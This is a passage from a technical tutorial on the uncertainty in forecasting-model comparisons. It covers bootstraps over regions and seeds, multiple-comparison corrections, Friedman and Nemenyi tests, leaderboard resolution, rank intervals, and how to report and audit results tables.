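The combined standard error is 0.0502, and 99% of the variance comes from regions. Doubling the number of runs would barely change the standard error, but doubling the number of regions would reduce it to about 0.036 if the new regions varied as much as the existing ones.

For scores that aren't simple averages, a researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples regions and runs independently:

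1. Draw as many regions as there are in the test, with replacement.
2. Draw runs of A and runs of B, also with replacement. If the runs come in meaningful pairs, draw the pairs.
3. Use the same drawn runs for every drawn region, compute both models' scores and record the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

Using the same drawn runs for every region preserves the shifts that the regions share. Drawing new runs for each region would make those shifts partly cancel, reducing the run-to-run part of the standard error from 0.005 to 0.0025, as though each region had its own independently trained model.

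With only four regions, this bootstrap is unreliable and the t interval is the better choice. Resampling the regions alone can produce only five average differences, from −0.10 (the North drawn four times) to +0.10 (the North never drawn). The middle 95% of the resampled averages runs from −0.05 to 0.10, less than half as wide as the t interval of −0.11 to 0.21.

If each dataset or region has its own model, run 3 on one dataset has no connection with run 3 on another. *MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-level bootstrap for this case. It compares 30 methods of generating long synthetic time series on nine datasets with ten seeds each, partly by training forecasting models on the synthetic data and testing them on real data. The bootstrap starts from the difference between two methods for each dataset and seed. It then draws nine datasets with replacement, draws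 seeds within each, and repeats this 2,000 times. This keeps the pairing of methods and treats the datasets, rather than the 90 combinations of dataset and seed, as the independent evidence.

When a separate model is trained for each dataset, each dataset's average has its own run-to-run noise, so the spread between averages already includes that noise. A t-test on one average per dataset is therefore enough when the score is a simple average. Resampling seeds as well as datasets counts some of the noise twice and makes the interval slightly too wide, but the effect is small when results vary much more between datasets than between runs.

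Varshavskiy and colleagues conclude that their statistical power depends mainly on the number of datasets. With nine datasets, the smallest one-sided p-value their Wilcoxon test can give is about 0.002, however many seeds they add. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* has only four datasets. A method that beat its baseline on all four would have a two-sided p-value of 0.125 in a sign-flip test across datasets.

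The main run of *MarathonTS* also shows why it is important to check what a second level contains. To save computing time, it trained two of its generators only once per dataset, so for those two the ten seeds changed the sampling of synthetic data but not the trained generator. The test data were also fixed, so the intervals do not include uncertainty about other periods.

Periods can enter the calculation the same way as regions and runs. In the example, the quarterly shocks shift all regions together and are unrelated to the training runs, so the variances add.

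| What could change | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0.005 | 10 |
| Training runs and quarters | 0.033 | 1.5 |
| Training runs and regions | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| Training runs, quarters and regions | 0.060 | 0.8 |

The electricity company that serves only these four regions and retrains its models should use the second row. A researcher who recommends B for other regions in future years needs the last row.

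## Ranking many models at once

The number of pairwise comparisons in a results table grows much faster than the number of models. Six models form 15 pairs, and the 128 entries on one large public leaderboard form 8,128. A test at the 5% level finds a difference in about one in twenty pairs of equally good models, so a long table will usually contain some statistically significant gaps even if no model is better than any other.

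### False winners and the Holm correction

Suppose six models are equally good and a researcher tests all 15 pairs at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant gap would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%. Tests that share a model are correlated, which lowers the chance to 37% if the six scores are independent and equally noisy. With ten models it rises to 63%. Testing only the best of the six models against the worst gives the same 37% chance, because the researcher has to look at all the scores to find that pair.

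The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. As Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) explain in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, it works however the tests depend on one another:

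1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the differences before that point are significant.

Earlier comparisons set model A's five training runs against four rivals. The table applies Holm's procedure to those four p-values.

| Rival of model A | Relative error | p | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
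|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.825 | below 0.00001 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Model with an overlapping interval | 0.857 | 0.007 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Classical method | 0.885 | 0.047 | 0.025 | No |
| Model C | 0.870 | 0.35 | 0.05 | No |

On its own, the gap to the classical method was significant. As one of four comparisons it is not.

The correction depends on which comparisons the researcher set out to make. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* distinguishes comparing every pair of models from comparing one new model with the existing ones. With six models, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01 if the new model is compared with the other five, and below 0.0033 if all 15 pairs are compared. The researcher has to choose between the two before seeing the results. Versions of a model that the researcher tested but left out of the table also count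 as comparisons.

### Mean ranks, the Friedman test and the critical difference

To compare many models on many datasets, machine-learning researchers often replace the errors with ranks. On each dataset the best model gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied models share the average of their ranks. A model's mean rank Rⱼ is its average over the N datasets. If all k models are equally good, each has an expected mean rank of (k + 1)/2. The Friedman test measures how far the mean ranks are from this value:

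χ² = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

The researcher compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the four-region example, the regions serve as the datasets. Model A ranks 1st in the North and 2nd elsewhere, model B ranks 2nd in the North and 1st elsewhere, and the baseline is always 3rd. Their mean ranks are 1.75, 1.25 and 3. The squared differences between these and the average rank of 2 add up to 1.625. Multiplying by the test's scaling factor of 4 gives χ² = 6.5 and p = 0.039.

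A significant Friedman test shows that the models are not all equal, but not which ones differ. The Nemenyi test answers that with a critical difference. Two models differ significantly if the gap between their mean ranks is at least

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The multiplier q is 2.34 for three models, 2.85 for six and 3.03 for eight. It comes from the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of k equally good models, so it corrects for testing all pairs.

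For the example, CD = 2.34 × √(12/24) = 1.66. Model B is significantly better than the baseline, with an average-rank gap of 1.75. Model A's gap of 1.25 is not significant, although it beat the baseline in all four regions, because four regions are too few for the test to detect a gap of that size.

In the Friedman test, N has to count independent datasets. *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting* (2022) gives a Friedman statistic of 237.2 for the MASE of 14 models on 12 datasets. The largest possible value is 12 × 13 = 156, reached only if every model has the same rank on all the datasets. The researchers must have counted several horizons of each dataset as separate datasets. Their conclusion that the models differ probably still holds, since even a third of 237.2 is far above the 5% threshold of 22.4.

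Checking a few ranks by hand can catch software errors. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) revises a published ranking of methods that predict software faults. Someone had noticed that one method had a higher average score than another but a lower rank score, which was due to an error in the code for the Nemenyi test.

### Six models on fourteen datasets

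Papers that introduce a forecasting network usually report that it beats its rivals in almost every comparison. PatchTST reportedly had the lowest mean squared error in 87.5% of comparisons, TimeXer in 85.7% and TimeMixer in 93.8%. These results can't all hold for the same rivals and data. For *Position*, a preprint on long-horizon forecasting, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained five leading networks on 14 datasets. They gave each network 40 tuning trials, chose the settings by validation error, and trained the final version with three seeds. The preprint covers more than 3,500 trained networks.

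The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the comparison to eight models on 14 datasets, with about 5,000 networks trained in the tuning searches. It also concludes that slight changes to the experimental setup can overturn claims of progress. The detailed results below come from the preprint.

Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had a mean squared error of 0.57, ahead of TimeXer at 0.71, PatchTST at 0.74 and DLinear, a simple linear model, at 0.80. Almost all of its lead over TimeXer came from one dataset, MotorImagery. Without that dataset, iTransformer was still first, but the lead shrank from 0.142 to 0.003.

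Brigato and colleagues averaged the errors on six of the datasets over three of the four horizons, and leaving out the fourth changed which model ranked first.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 | TimeXer |
| 192 steps | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 | TimeXer |
| 336 steps | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 | DLinear |
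| 720 steps | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 | iTransformer |

Three of the four winners lead by 0.004 or less. DLinear, the other winner, wins because leaving out 336 steps removes one unusually bad result. Its average error, as implied by the four rows, was about 0.68 at 336 steps and only 0.47 at 720, although longer forecasts are normally harder.

How datasets are counted also affects a model's share of wins. iTransformer's developers averaged its results over the four similar ETT datasets, which raised its reported share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%.

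Brigato and colleagues then built a sixth model, iPatch, by combining ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best mean rank.

| Model | Mean rank among six |
|---|---|
| iPatch | 3.07 |
| TimeXer | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 3.50 |
| TimeMixer | 3.57 |
| DLinear | 3.71 |
| iTransformer | 3.71 |

The Friedman statistic was 1.14, with p = 0.95. If the six models were ranked at random on each dataset, their mean ranks would differ by at least this much 95% of the time. The critical difference is 2.85 × √(42/84) = 2.0 rank places, but the gap between the best and worst mean ranks is only 0.64. It would take about 140 datasets for a gap that small to reach the critical difference. With 14 datasets, the test can detect only very large differences in rank, so the result doesn't show that the six models are equally good. With eight models, the critical difference on 14 datasets rises to 2.8.

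The preprint also counts wins for each pair of models and applies a sign test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. It reports one significant difference, with iPatch beating iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets (p = 0.05). The exact two-sided p-value is 2 × 470/16,384 = 0.057, slightly above 0.05 even before any correction for multiple comparisons. If all six models were equally good, we would expect 15 × 0.057 = 0.86 pairs with a split at least this uneven. To pass Holm's procedure for 15 pairs, a model would have to win on at least 13 of the 14 datasets.

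This pair could arguably be treated separately, since iPatch is a modified iTransformer and the obvious test was whether it improved on the original. A one-sided test planned in advance would give p = 0.029. But Brigato and colleagues describe the result as part of a search through all the pairs, and four of the 14 datasets are the closely related ETT series.

### Resampling the tasks in fev-bench

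Shchur and colleagues avoid the Nemenyi test in their benchmark because it is often conservative and gives only a yes or no for each pair. They use intervals that also show the size of the difference. A model's average win rate follows directly from its mean rank. Among M models, one with rank r on a task beats M − r of the other M − 1, so

win rate = (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

In the four-region example, this gives (3 − 1.75)/2 = 0.625 for A, which won 5 of 8 comparisons, and 0.875 for B, which won 7 of 8.

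To see whether one model's lead over another would survive a different choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues use a paired bootstrap:

1. Arrange the errors in a table with one row per task and one column per model.
2. Draw 100 rows with replacement, keeping each row whole, so that every model faces the same drawn tasks.
3. For each pair of models, compute the share of drawn tasks that one wins against the other, and the skill score of one with the other as its baseline.
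4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

A win rate interval entirely above 50%, or a skill score interval entirely above zero, indicates a lead that doesn't depend on a few tasks. Shchur and colleagues give no intervals for a model's average score, because these would ignore that all models tend to do badly on the same tasks.

If we use the four regions as the tasks, B's win rate against A is 75% (interval 25% to 100%), and its skill score against A is 0.057 (interval −0.06 to 0.11). We can't pick a clear winner from either interval, and both are probably too narrow because there are only four regions.

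On the 100 tasks of fev-bench, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of every other model. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 ranked second and third, but their results were too close to separate. TiRex had the higher skill score on probabilistic forecasts (42.6% against 42.2%), and TimesFM-2.5 had the higher score on point forecasts (30.2% against 30.0%).

The comparison requires a result from every model on every task, which is a problem when a pretrained model has already seen some of the data. Shchur and colleagues replace that model's results on the affected tasks with those of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Removing those tasks for all models would also be fair, but each new submission could then shrink the benchmark.

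### The resolution of a leaderboard

A public leaderboard ranks models that many teams submit and score on the same datasets. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated the resolution of six forecasting leaderboards, meaning the smallest true difference that each can reliably detect. For a pair of entries, they define it as the gap that a test at the 5% level finds 80% of the time:

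resolution = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × SE

SE is the standard error of the average difference between the two entries, and the two t values depend on its degrees of freedom. The formula extends the earlier power calculation to small samples. In that calculation, the sum was 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. A leaderboard's resolution is the median of the formula's result over the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten.

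Model B leads model A by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05 over the four regions and 3 degrees of freedom. The resolution is then about (3.18 + 0.98) × 0.05 = 0.21, about four times the observed lead.

GIFT-Eval is the largest of the leaderboards, with 128 entries in the study's snapshot of September 7, 2026. Each entry has a score for 97 configurations, where a configuration is one dataset at one sampling frequency and horizon. Those configurations come from only 28 datasets, and a model that does well on one configuration of a dataset tends to do well on the others. Sikder and Pillutla therefore treat the dataset as the independent unit and use a standard error that allows for correlation within each dataset.

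GIFT-Eval's resolution is 6.8 rank places, while the median gap between neighbours in the top ten is 0.91 and the whole top ten spans 11.0. Of the nine neighbouring pairs, only 9th and 10th place differ significantly (p = 0.036), and that difference is not significant after Holm's correction for nine pairs (p = 0.33). Entries further apart are easier to separate, and 12 of the 45 possible pairs in the top ten differ significantly before correction. Detecting a gap of the median size would take about 48 times as many datasets, or more than 1,300.

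In the table below, the ratio is the resolution divided by the median gap between neighbours on the leaderboard. A ratio above 1 means that at least half of these gaps are too small to detect.

| Leaderboard | Entries | Independent sources | Ratio | Neighbouring pairs that differ, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 128 | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 |
| fev-bench | 40 | 39 families of datasets | 3.6 | 0 |
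| Chronos Benchmark II | 21 | 19 sources | 19 | 0 |
| TIME | 43 | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 |
| BOOM, by series | 23 | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 |
| BOOM, by domain | 23 | 23 domains | 2.04 | 5 |

The exception is BOOM, a benchmark from the software-monitoring company Datadog. Its results distinguish all nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks if each of its 2,554 series is treated as independent. But series from the same domain may rise and fall together, in which case the 23 domains are the better unit and only five pairs can be distinguished. One domain supplies 44% of the rows. BOOM's data can support a finer ranking than the other leaderboards, but how much finer depends on how closely related its series are.

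Smaller sections of a leaderboard have less evidence behind them. On ten subsets of GIFT-Eval, such as hourly data or long horizons, no two adjacent entries in the ranking differed significantly. The ratio reached 43 for the six configurations on economics and finance.

The resolution can also worsen as a leaderboard grows. By mid-November, GIFT-Eval displayed 170 entries and its resolution was 17.28 places, 36 times the median gap of 0.48. The datasets hadn't changed, but many new entries had joined an already crowded leaderboard. Small differences in error now moved an entry past more of the others, so its rank varied more across datasets.

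### False alarms from the bootstrap

Treating configurations as independent makes too many differences between models appear significant. Sikder and Pillutla simulated 4,000 leaderboards with GIFT-Eval's layout and no true differences between models. When the configurations within a dataset were correlated, resampling individual configurations produced a false difference 10–35% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

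They also tried a stricter percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled differences, as fev-bench does. They declared a difference only if zero fell outside two intervals, one from resampling configurations and one from resampling whole datasets. The bootstrap's false-alarm rate was still 6.0–9.5% with correlated configurations. The rate for their own test stayed between 4.4% and 5.8% in all but the most extreme setting, where it reached 6.8%. On resampled data from GIFT-Eval's real top ten, their test's rate was 5.2%.

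Fev-bench computes its intervals by resampling its 100 tasks separately, although Sikder and Pillutla group those tasks into 39 families. If the same models tend to do well on tasks in the same family, the intervals are too narrow. Resampling whole families would be the natural correction, but with only 39 families, the intervals can still be somewhat too narrow.

### When an unrelated entry changes the order

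With mean ranks, as with win rates, adding a model can reverse the order of two others. More data would make such reversals rarer but not rule them out. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the histories of four leaderboards and found 43 reversals among top-ten entries that nobody had rerun, in 31 of 226 updates.

On September 7, 2026, three new entries joined GIFT-Eval. The table shows what happened to the mean ranks of three existing entries.

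| Entry | Mean rank before | Mean rank after |
|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | 20.59 | 22.24 |
| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | 22.15 |

The order of the three models reversed. All three ranked worse because the new models beat them on some configurations, but limix_moe dropped the most. The gaps between them were at most 0.26 places before the update and 0.09 after it, far below the resolution.

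The same thing happened in fev-bench in October 2026, when adding a small new model moved TimesFM-3 past ChakraTS into second place. TimesFM-3's win rate fell from 85.26% to 84.91%, while ChakraTS's fell from 85.39% to 84.66%.

This also makes a ranking easy to manipulate. In a test on GIFT-Eval, adding a near-copy of an existing entry, with every error multiplied by 1.000001, reordered the top ten in 42 of 128 cases. The geometric mean of relative errors produced no reversals on any of the four leaderboards, because each entry's score depends only on its own errors and a fixed baseline.

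### For and against mean ranks

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the Nemenyi test's result for two models depends on which other models are in the comparison. They recommend testing each pair using only the two models' scores, for example with a sign test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

Whether two models differ significantly in the Nemenyi test can depend on the other models in the comparison. Suppose a comparison covers six models and 14 datasets, and model X beats model Y on every dataset, which gives p = 0.0001 in a sign test. If the other four models are always worse than both, the mean ranks of X and Y differ by 1.0, which is below the critical difference of 2.0 and so not significant. If X and Y have the same results but the other four models always fall between them, the mean ranks differ by 5.0, which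 is highly significant.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose X beats Y on only 8 of the 14 datasets, but the other four models all rank between them on those 8 and none do on the other 6. The gap in mean rank is (8 × 5 − 6 × 1)/14 = 2.4, which is significant, while the sign test gives p = 0.79. The models in between could be taken as evidence that X wins by more than it loses, but comparing the errors directly would show this more accurately.

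The best argument for ranks is that they limit the influence of any one dataset. In the preprint by Brigato and colleagues, TimeMixer failed to converge on exchange-rate data and had an average squared error of 33,705 there. This raised its average over the 14 datasets to 2,408, while the other four networks each averaged below 0.8. The five networks' mean ranks ran from 2.93 to 3.21, and TimeMixer's was 3.00. Ranking kept one failure from obscuring the results on the other 13 datasets, though a user who needs exchange-rate forecasts would want to know about that failure.

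Sikder and Pillutla found a similar benefit in GIFT-Eval. An entry's geometric mean does not depend on the other entries, but a single dataset, most often one on solar power, often accounted for more than half of the variance in a comparison. Their test on the geometric mean then found false differences 15.7% of the time, against 5.2% for mean ranks. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on one average per dataset lowered the rate to 5.6%. That test compares how entries do on a typical dataset, which is not quite what the geometric mean measures.

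An entry's position can depend heavily on which of the two scores is used. One entry on GIFT-Eval was 43rd by mean rank and 7th by geometric mean.

### One result per model

Leaderboards usually list one result per model for each task, so readers can't calculate a standard deviation across runs. The standard error across datasets includes run-to-run noise only if each dataset has a separately trained network.

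Like the global models in the four-region example, a pretrained model makes every forecast from a single set of weights, so its place in the ranking applies only to the released weights. That is enough for someone who plans to download them, but it doesn't show a researcher whether one architecture or pretraining method is better than another.

How a team runs a model can matter more than the seed. Sikder and Pillutla gave four open models only the last 512 steps of each series instead of the longer history that their documentation specifies. On 70 configurations, the error of TimesFM-2.5 and of Toto rose by 15.3%, and that of Moirai-2.0 by 6.2%. They could not establish an effect for Chronos-Bolt. By comparison, GIFT-Eval's entire top ten spans 11.8% on the same configurations. The history length is the same on every dataset, so standard errors do not include its effect.

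Toto also draws random forecast paths. On 12 of the configurations, taking the median of 256 paths gave scores between 0.769 and 0.771 across three seeds, while requesting a single point forecast gave 0.813. Leaderboards don't record either setting.

### Groups and rank intervals

A leaderboard can show groups when the order of its entries is uncertain. Sikder and Pillutla define the leading tier as the top entry plus every entry that does not differ significantly from it. On GIFT-Eval, the tier has 3 entries by mean rank and 16 by geometric mean with the signed-rank test.

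GIFT-Eval's top ten systems all choose among or combine several forecasting models for each series, and nine provide no code for reproducing their results. The larger tier also includes TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model with public weights. A user could reasonably prefer it, although being in the same tier doesn't prove that it is as accurate as the leader.

Groups can overlap. In the four-region example, the Nemenyi test separates B from the baseline but doesn't separate A from either, so a chart has to show A in two groups, one with B and one with the baseline. An erratic model is also harder to separate from the leader than a steady one with the same average, so it can enter the leading tier more easily.

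A rank interval gives the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini construct one for a model on each task by testing it against all the others, with Holm's correction. With 1 as the best rank, the interval starts at one plus the number of models that are significantly better and ends at the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If 3 of 20 models are significantly better and 8 are significantly worse, the interval runs from 4 to 12.

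Bootstrapping the ranks is simpler but unreliable when models are equally good. In simulations with tied models, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while test-based intervals contained them 98% of the time.

To predict a model's rank on a new task, Neuhof and Benjamini sort the lower ends of its intervals over all tasks, and separately the upper ends. A low value from the first list and a high value from the second form the predicted interval. The method assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones, and it needs many tasks to guarantee high coverage. In the four-region example, A ranks 1st in one region and 2nd in three, and B does the reverse. Both get an interval from 1 to 2, and with four regions the method guarantees at most 55% coverage.

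Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 44 models on 51 datasets from TabArena, a benchmark for prediction from tables of data, with a guaranteed coverage of 45%. Two of the leading models, RealMLP and CAT, had identical rank intervals for a new dataset, but for different reasons. CAT's rank was uncertain on most datasets. RealMLP's was precise on some datasets and uncertain on others, and it was most reliable on regression tasks, where the goal is to predict a number. Ranks also don't show how much the models' scores differ, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest reporting the scores alongside the intervals.

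## Writing the results table and checking a published one

One small table can show the scores, the run-to-run noise and the uncertainty of the gap between two models across four regions. In the table below, the first column gives the baseline's mean absolute error, and the next two give the relative errors of models A and B. The last column is A's relative error minus B's, so a positive number means that B was better.

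| | Baseline | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 0.800 | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| South | 20 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| East | 10 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| West | 5 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Mean of the four regions | | 0.875 ± 0.0079 | 0.825 ± 0.0079 | 0.050 |
| 95% interval over runs | | | | 0.038 to 0.062 |
| 95% interval over regions | | | | −0.11 to 0.21 |

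A suitable caption would be:

> The table shows the relative error (mean absolute error divided by the baseline's) of two global models; lower is better. The mean gives each region equal weight. ± is the sample standard deviation of that mean over five training runs, which differ in initial weights and data order. All runs of a model use the same settings, chosen in a search of 40 trials on validation data. All ten runs converged. The interval over runs comes from Welch's t-test, and the interval over regions comes from a t-test on the four regional differences.

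The regional rows let readers apply their own weights. Readers can multiply each relative error by the baseline's error to recover the mean absolute errors, then use those to calculate each model's total error. With 50 regions, these rows can go into a data file, but the table should still show how many regions each model wins and its largest regional gains and losses. If the variation across runs differs between regions, each regional score needs its own standard deviation.

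If the test covers several independent periods, the table should include a third interval. For the six quarterly forecasts used earlier to illustrate shared shocks, it would run from −0.03 to 0.13.

Three sentences of text are enough to go with these numbers:

> Averaged over the four regions, model B's error was 17.5% lower than the baseline's, and model A's was 12.5% lower. Model A did better than B in the North, the largest region. Retraining the models is unlikely to change which has the lower average error on the same regions and dates, but four regions are too few to show which would do better elsewhere.

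"Model B significantly outperforms model A in regional forecasting (p < 0.00001)" is an overclaim. The p-value is correct, but it comes from the five training runs. "Regional forecasting" refers to regions in general, and the p-value for that broader claim is 0.39.

### What belongs in the caption

Leaving any of six items out of the caption can mislead a reader, as results from the earlier sections show.

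| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What varied between runs | Changing only the initial weights leaves out the noise from data order, data splits and tuning |
| Number of runs | A gap of one standard deviation has p = 0.29 with three runs per model and 0.04 with ten |
| Meaning of ± | For model A, ±0.0035, ±0.0079, ±0.0098 and ±0.05 are all correct under some definition |
| Weights of the regions | B wins with equal weights, A with weights based on size |
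| Whether each run had its own tuning | After a single search, the true standard error of A's average could be 0.0087 instead of 0.0035 |
| Treatment of failed runs | Dropping them can reverse the order of two models |

### What conferences ask authors to report

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission and, according to its template for authors, rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in one or two sentences. A "no" is acceptable with a good reason, and the template's example is that error bars would take too much computing.

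Under the template, authors also have to match their claims to their results, including claims about how far they expect those results to generalize. They should also discuss whether they tested their method on only a few datasets or with only a few runs. An author who followed this guidance would not write the sentence about "regional forecasting".

*standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) quotes several versions of the question about error bars. The 2021 version was a single line about whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. The 2023 version also mentioned other information about statistical significance, and in 2024 authors had to state which sources of variation the bars capture.

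Recht finds the 2021 question reasonable because it is useful to know whether a result is stable, as in training a classification network, or varies wildly, as in some reinforcement learning. Recht sees the additions as "statistics creep". For forecasting, though, the 2024 addition is probably the most useful part, because ± can mean variation between runs or between regions.

An older list, McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, has items for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the method for choosing the settings, a clear definition of the statistic, an average with a measure of variation, and the running time or energy use. Such lists cover all of machine learning, so an author could complete one and still omit the region weights or how few independent periods the test contains.

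### Two papers that label their numbers carefully

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *LoRA Adaptation Strength in Aurora—WRF*, tested rainfall forecasts for the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region of China. Aurora, a large pretrained weather model, supplied the large-scale weather to WRF, a regional simulation that forecast the rain. Liu and Zhang trained a small adjustment to Aurora, applied it at five strengths from zero to full, and compared the results with a control that used GFS, a conventional global forecast. Each of the six versions made forecasts from 17 start dates in 2023 for 356 grid cells.

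Their main score is the critical success index for heavy rain, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Higher is better. For each of 49 overlapping 24-hour windows, they summed the counts over all cells and start dates and computed the score, then averaged the 49 scores. They also computed a separate score for each start date.

| | Pooled score | Average over start dates ± standard deviation | Start dates with a defined score |
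|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora without the adjustment | 0.216 | 0.037 ± 0.082 | 12 |
| GFS control | 0.144 | 0.037 ± 0.056 | 10 |

Aurora is well ahead of GFS on the pooled score but level with it on the average over dates. Pooling gives most weight to dates with widespread heavy rain, while the average counts every date equally, including dry ones, when a single false alarm makes the score zero. Writing "0.216 ± 0.082" would therefore combine the value of one score with the spread of the other.

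Liu and Zhang avoid this by leaving the standard deviations off their chart of pooled scores. They list them in a separate table with the number of valid dates, and explain that the standard deviations are neither confidence intervals nor standard errors for the pooled score. They also explain that when heavy rain was neither forecast nor observed on a date, the index is 0/0, and they leave that date out of the average instead of counting it as zero.

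Liu and Zhang also disclose the limits of their evaluation. They chose five of the 17 dates for their heavy rain, and they had looked at all 17 repeatedly during development. They trained the adjustment only once, so none of their standard deviations measures variation between training runs.

*TinyCast* reports three training runs for its released version and notes that every other difference comes from a single run. In one such run, without the component that detects seasonal cycles, the model's error was 0.7814, compared with an average of 0.7743 for the three normal runs. The increase of 0.0071 is about eight times the range of those three runs, but it was indistinguishable from zero over the 97 test settings. Like the two intervals for models A and B, this suggests the effect would persist after retraining but might not appear on other data.

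Each comparison with a rival model has two intervals, one from resampling the 97 settings and one from resampling the 28 datasets they come from. TinyCast's error was 0.0140 higher than that of Reverso-Nano, a slightly larger model. The interval over settings runs from 0.003 to 0.025 and the interval over datasets from −0.002 to 0.028. A symbol marks each difference whose interval over datasets includes zero, so readers can tell which kind of interval supports a claim.

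### Auditing a first place on ETTh1

*OrangeTree* presents a forecasting network that can handle several input and output lengths. In the paper's results, the network has the lowest mean squared error on the electricity dataset ETTh1.

| Model | Mean squared error | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OrangeTree, main results | 0.428 | 1 |
| OrangeTree, test of seeds | 0.432 ± 0.008 | 5 |
| CASA | 0.438 | No spread |
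| TQNet | 0.441 | No spread |
| DGraFormer | 0.442 | No spread |

Each score is an average over four horizons, from 96 to 720 hours, and over seven measurements of electricity transformers, so there are no regions to generalize from. The test data are the last fifth of a two-year hourly record, which is less than five months and fits only four non-overlapping forecasts at the longest horizon. The standard deviation over seeds does not include the uncertainty from such a short test.

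The 0.428 in the main results comes from one fixed seed, with which OrangeTree leads CASA by 0.010. Averaged over five seeds, the lead is 0.006. The single run differs from the average by half a standard deviation, which is ordinary chance variation. The tuning may also have favoured that seed, because the researchers used it throughout unless they stated otherwise and tuned two settings separately for each dataset and pair of lengths. The five-seed average is therefore the better estimate.

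The 0.008 could be the standard deviation of the four-horizon average or the average of four separate standard deviations. The difference matters because OrangeTree trains a separate network for each horizon in this comparison, so the noise may be independent between horizons. If it is, the second reading implies that the four-horizon average has a standard deviation of only about 0.004.

CASA has no reported spread, so whether noise could explain the gap depends on what the reader assumes about CASA's noise. The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier calculation for the gap of 0.006, and the last two use the smaller standard deviation of 0.004.

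| Standard deviation | CASA's score | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | One run with the same noise | 0.0088 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.008 | Exact | 0.0036 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.004 | One run with the same noise | 0.0044 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.004 | Exact | 0.0018 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

The gap is significant only under the most favourable combination of assumptions, which treats CASA as if its training involved no randomness. Under the assumptions in the first row, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.018 to 0.030, and detecting a true gap of 0.006 with 80% power would take about 28 runs of each model. With four networks per run, that is 112 trainings per model.

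**Where the competing models' scores come from.** *CASA* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2025) also reports 0.438 for its model on ETTh1, without a spread. Both papers also list six older models, so a reader can compare the two papers' numbers.

| Model | ETTh1, CASA paper | ETTh1, OrangeTree paper | ETTm1, CASA paper | ETTm1, OrangeTree paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASA | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
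| SOFTS | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.399 |
| iTransformer | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0.407 | 0.401 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| TSMixer | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.398 | 0.448 |
| TiDE | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.419 | 0.409 |
| DLinear | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.403 |

On ETTh1, all seven scores agree to three decimals. New training runs would hardly ever match so exactly, so most of these numbers were probably copied from earlier publications. Copying saves computing, but it means that different people tuned the competing models, with different budgets and an unknown number of runs.

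The two papers report different scores for all six older models on ETTm1. DLinear has 0.474 in one and 0.403 in the other, a difference about 70 times OrangeTree's standard deviation there. One of the two scores may be a copying error. Neither changes which model ranks first on ETTm1, because the best rival is TQNet at 0.377, but a reader who relied on either paper for DLinear's score could be badly misled.

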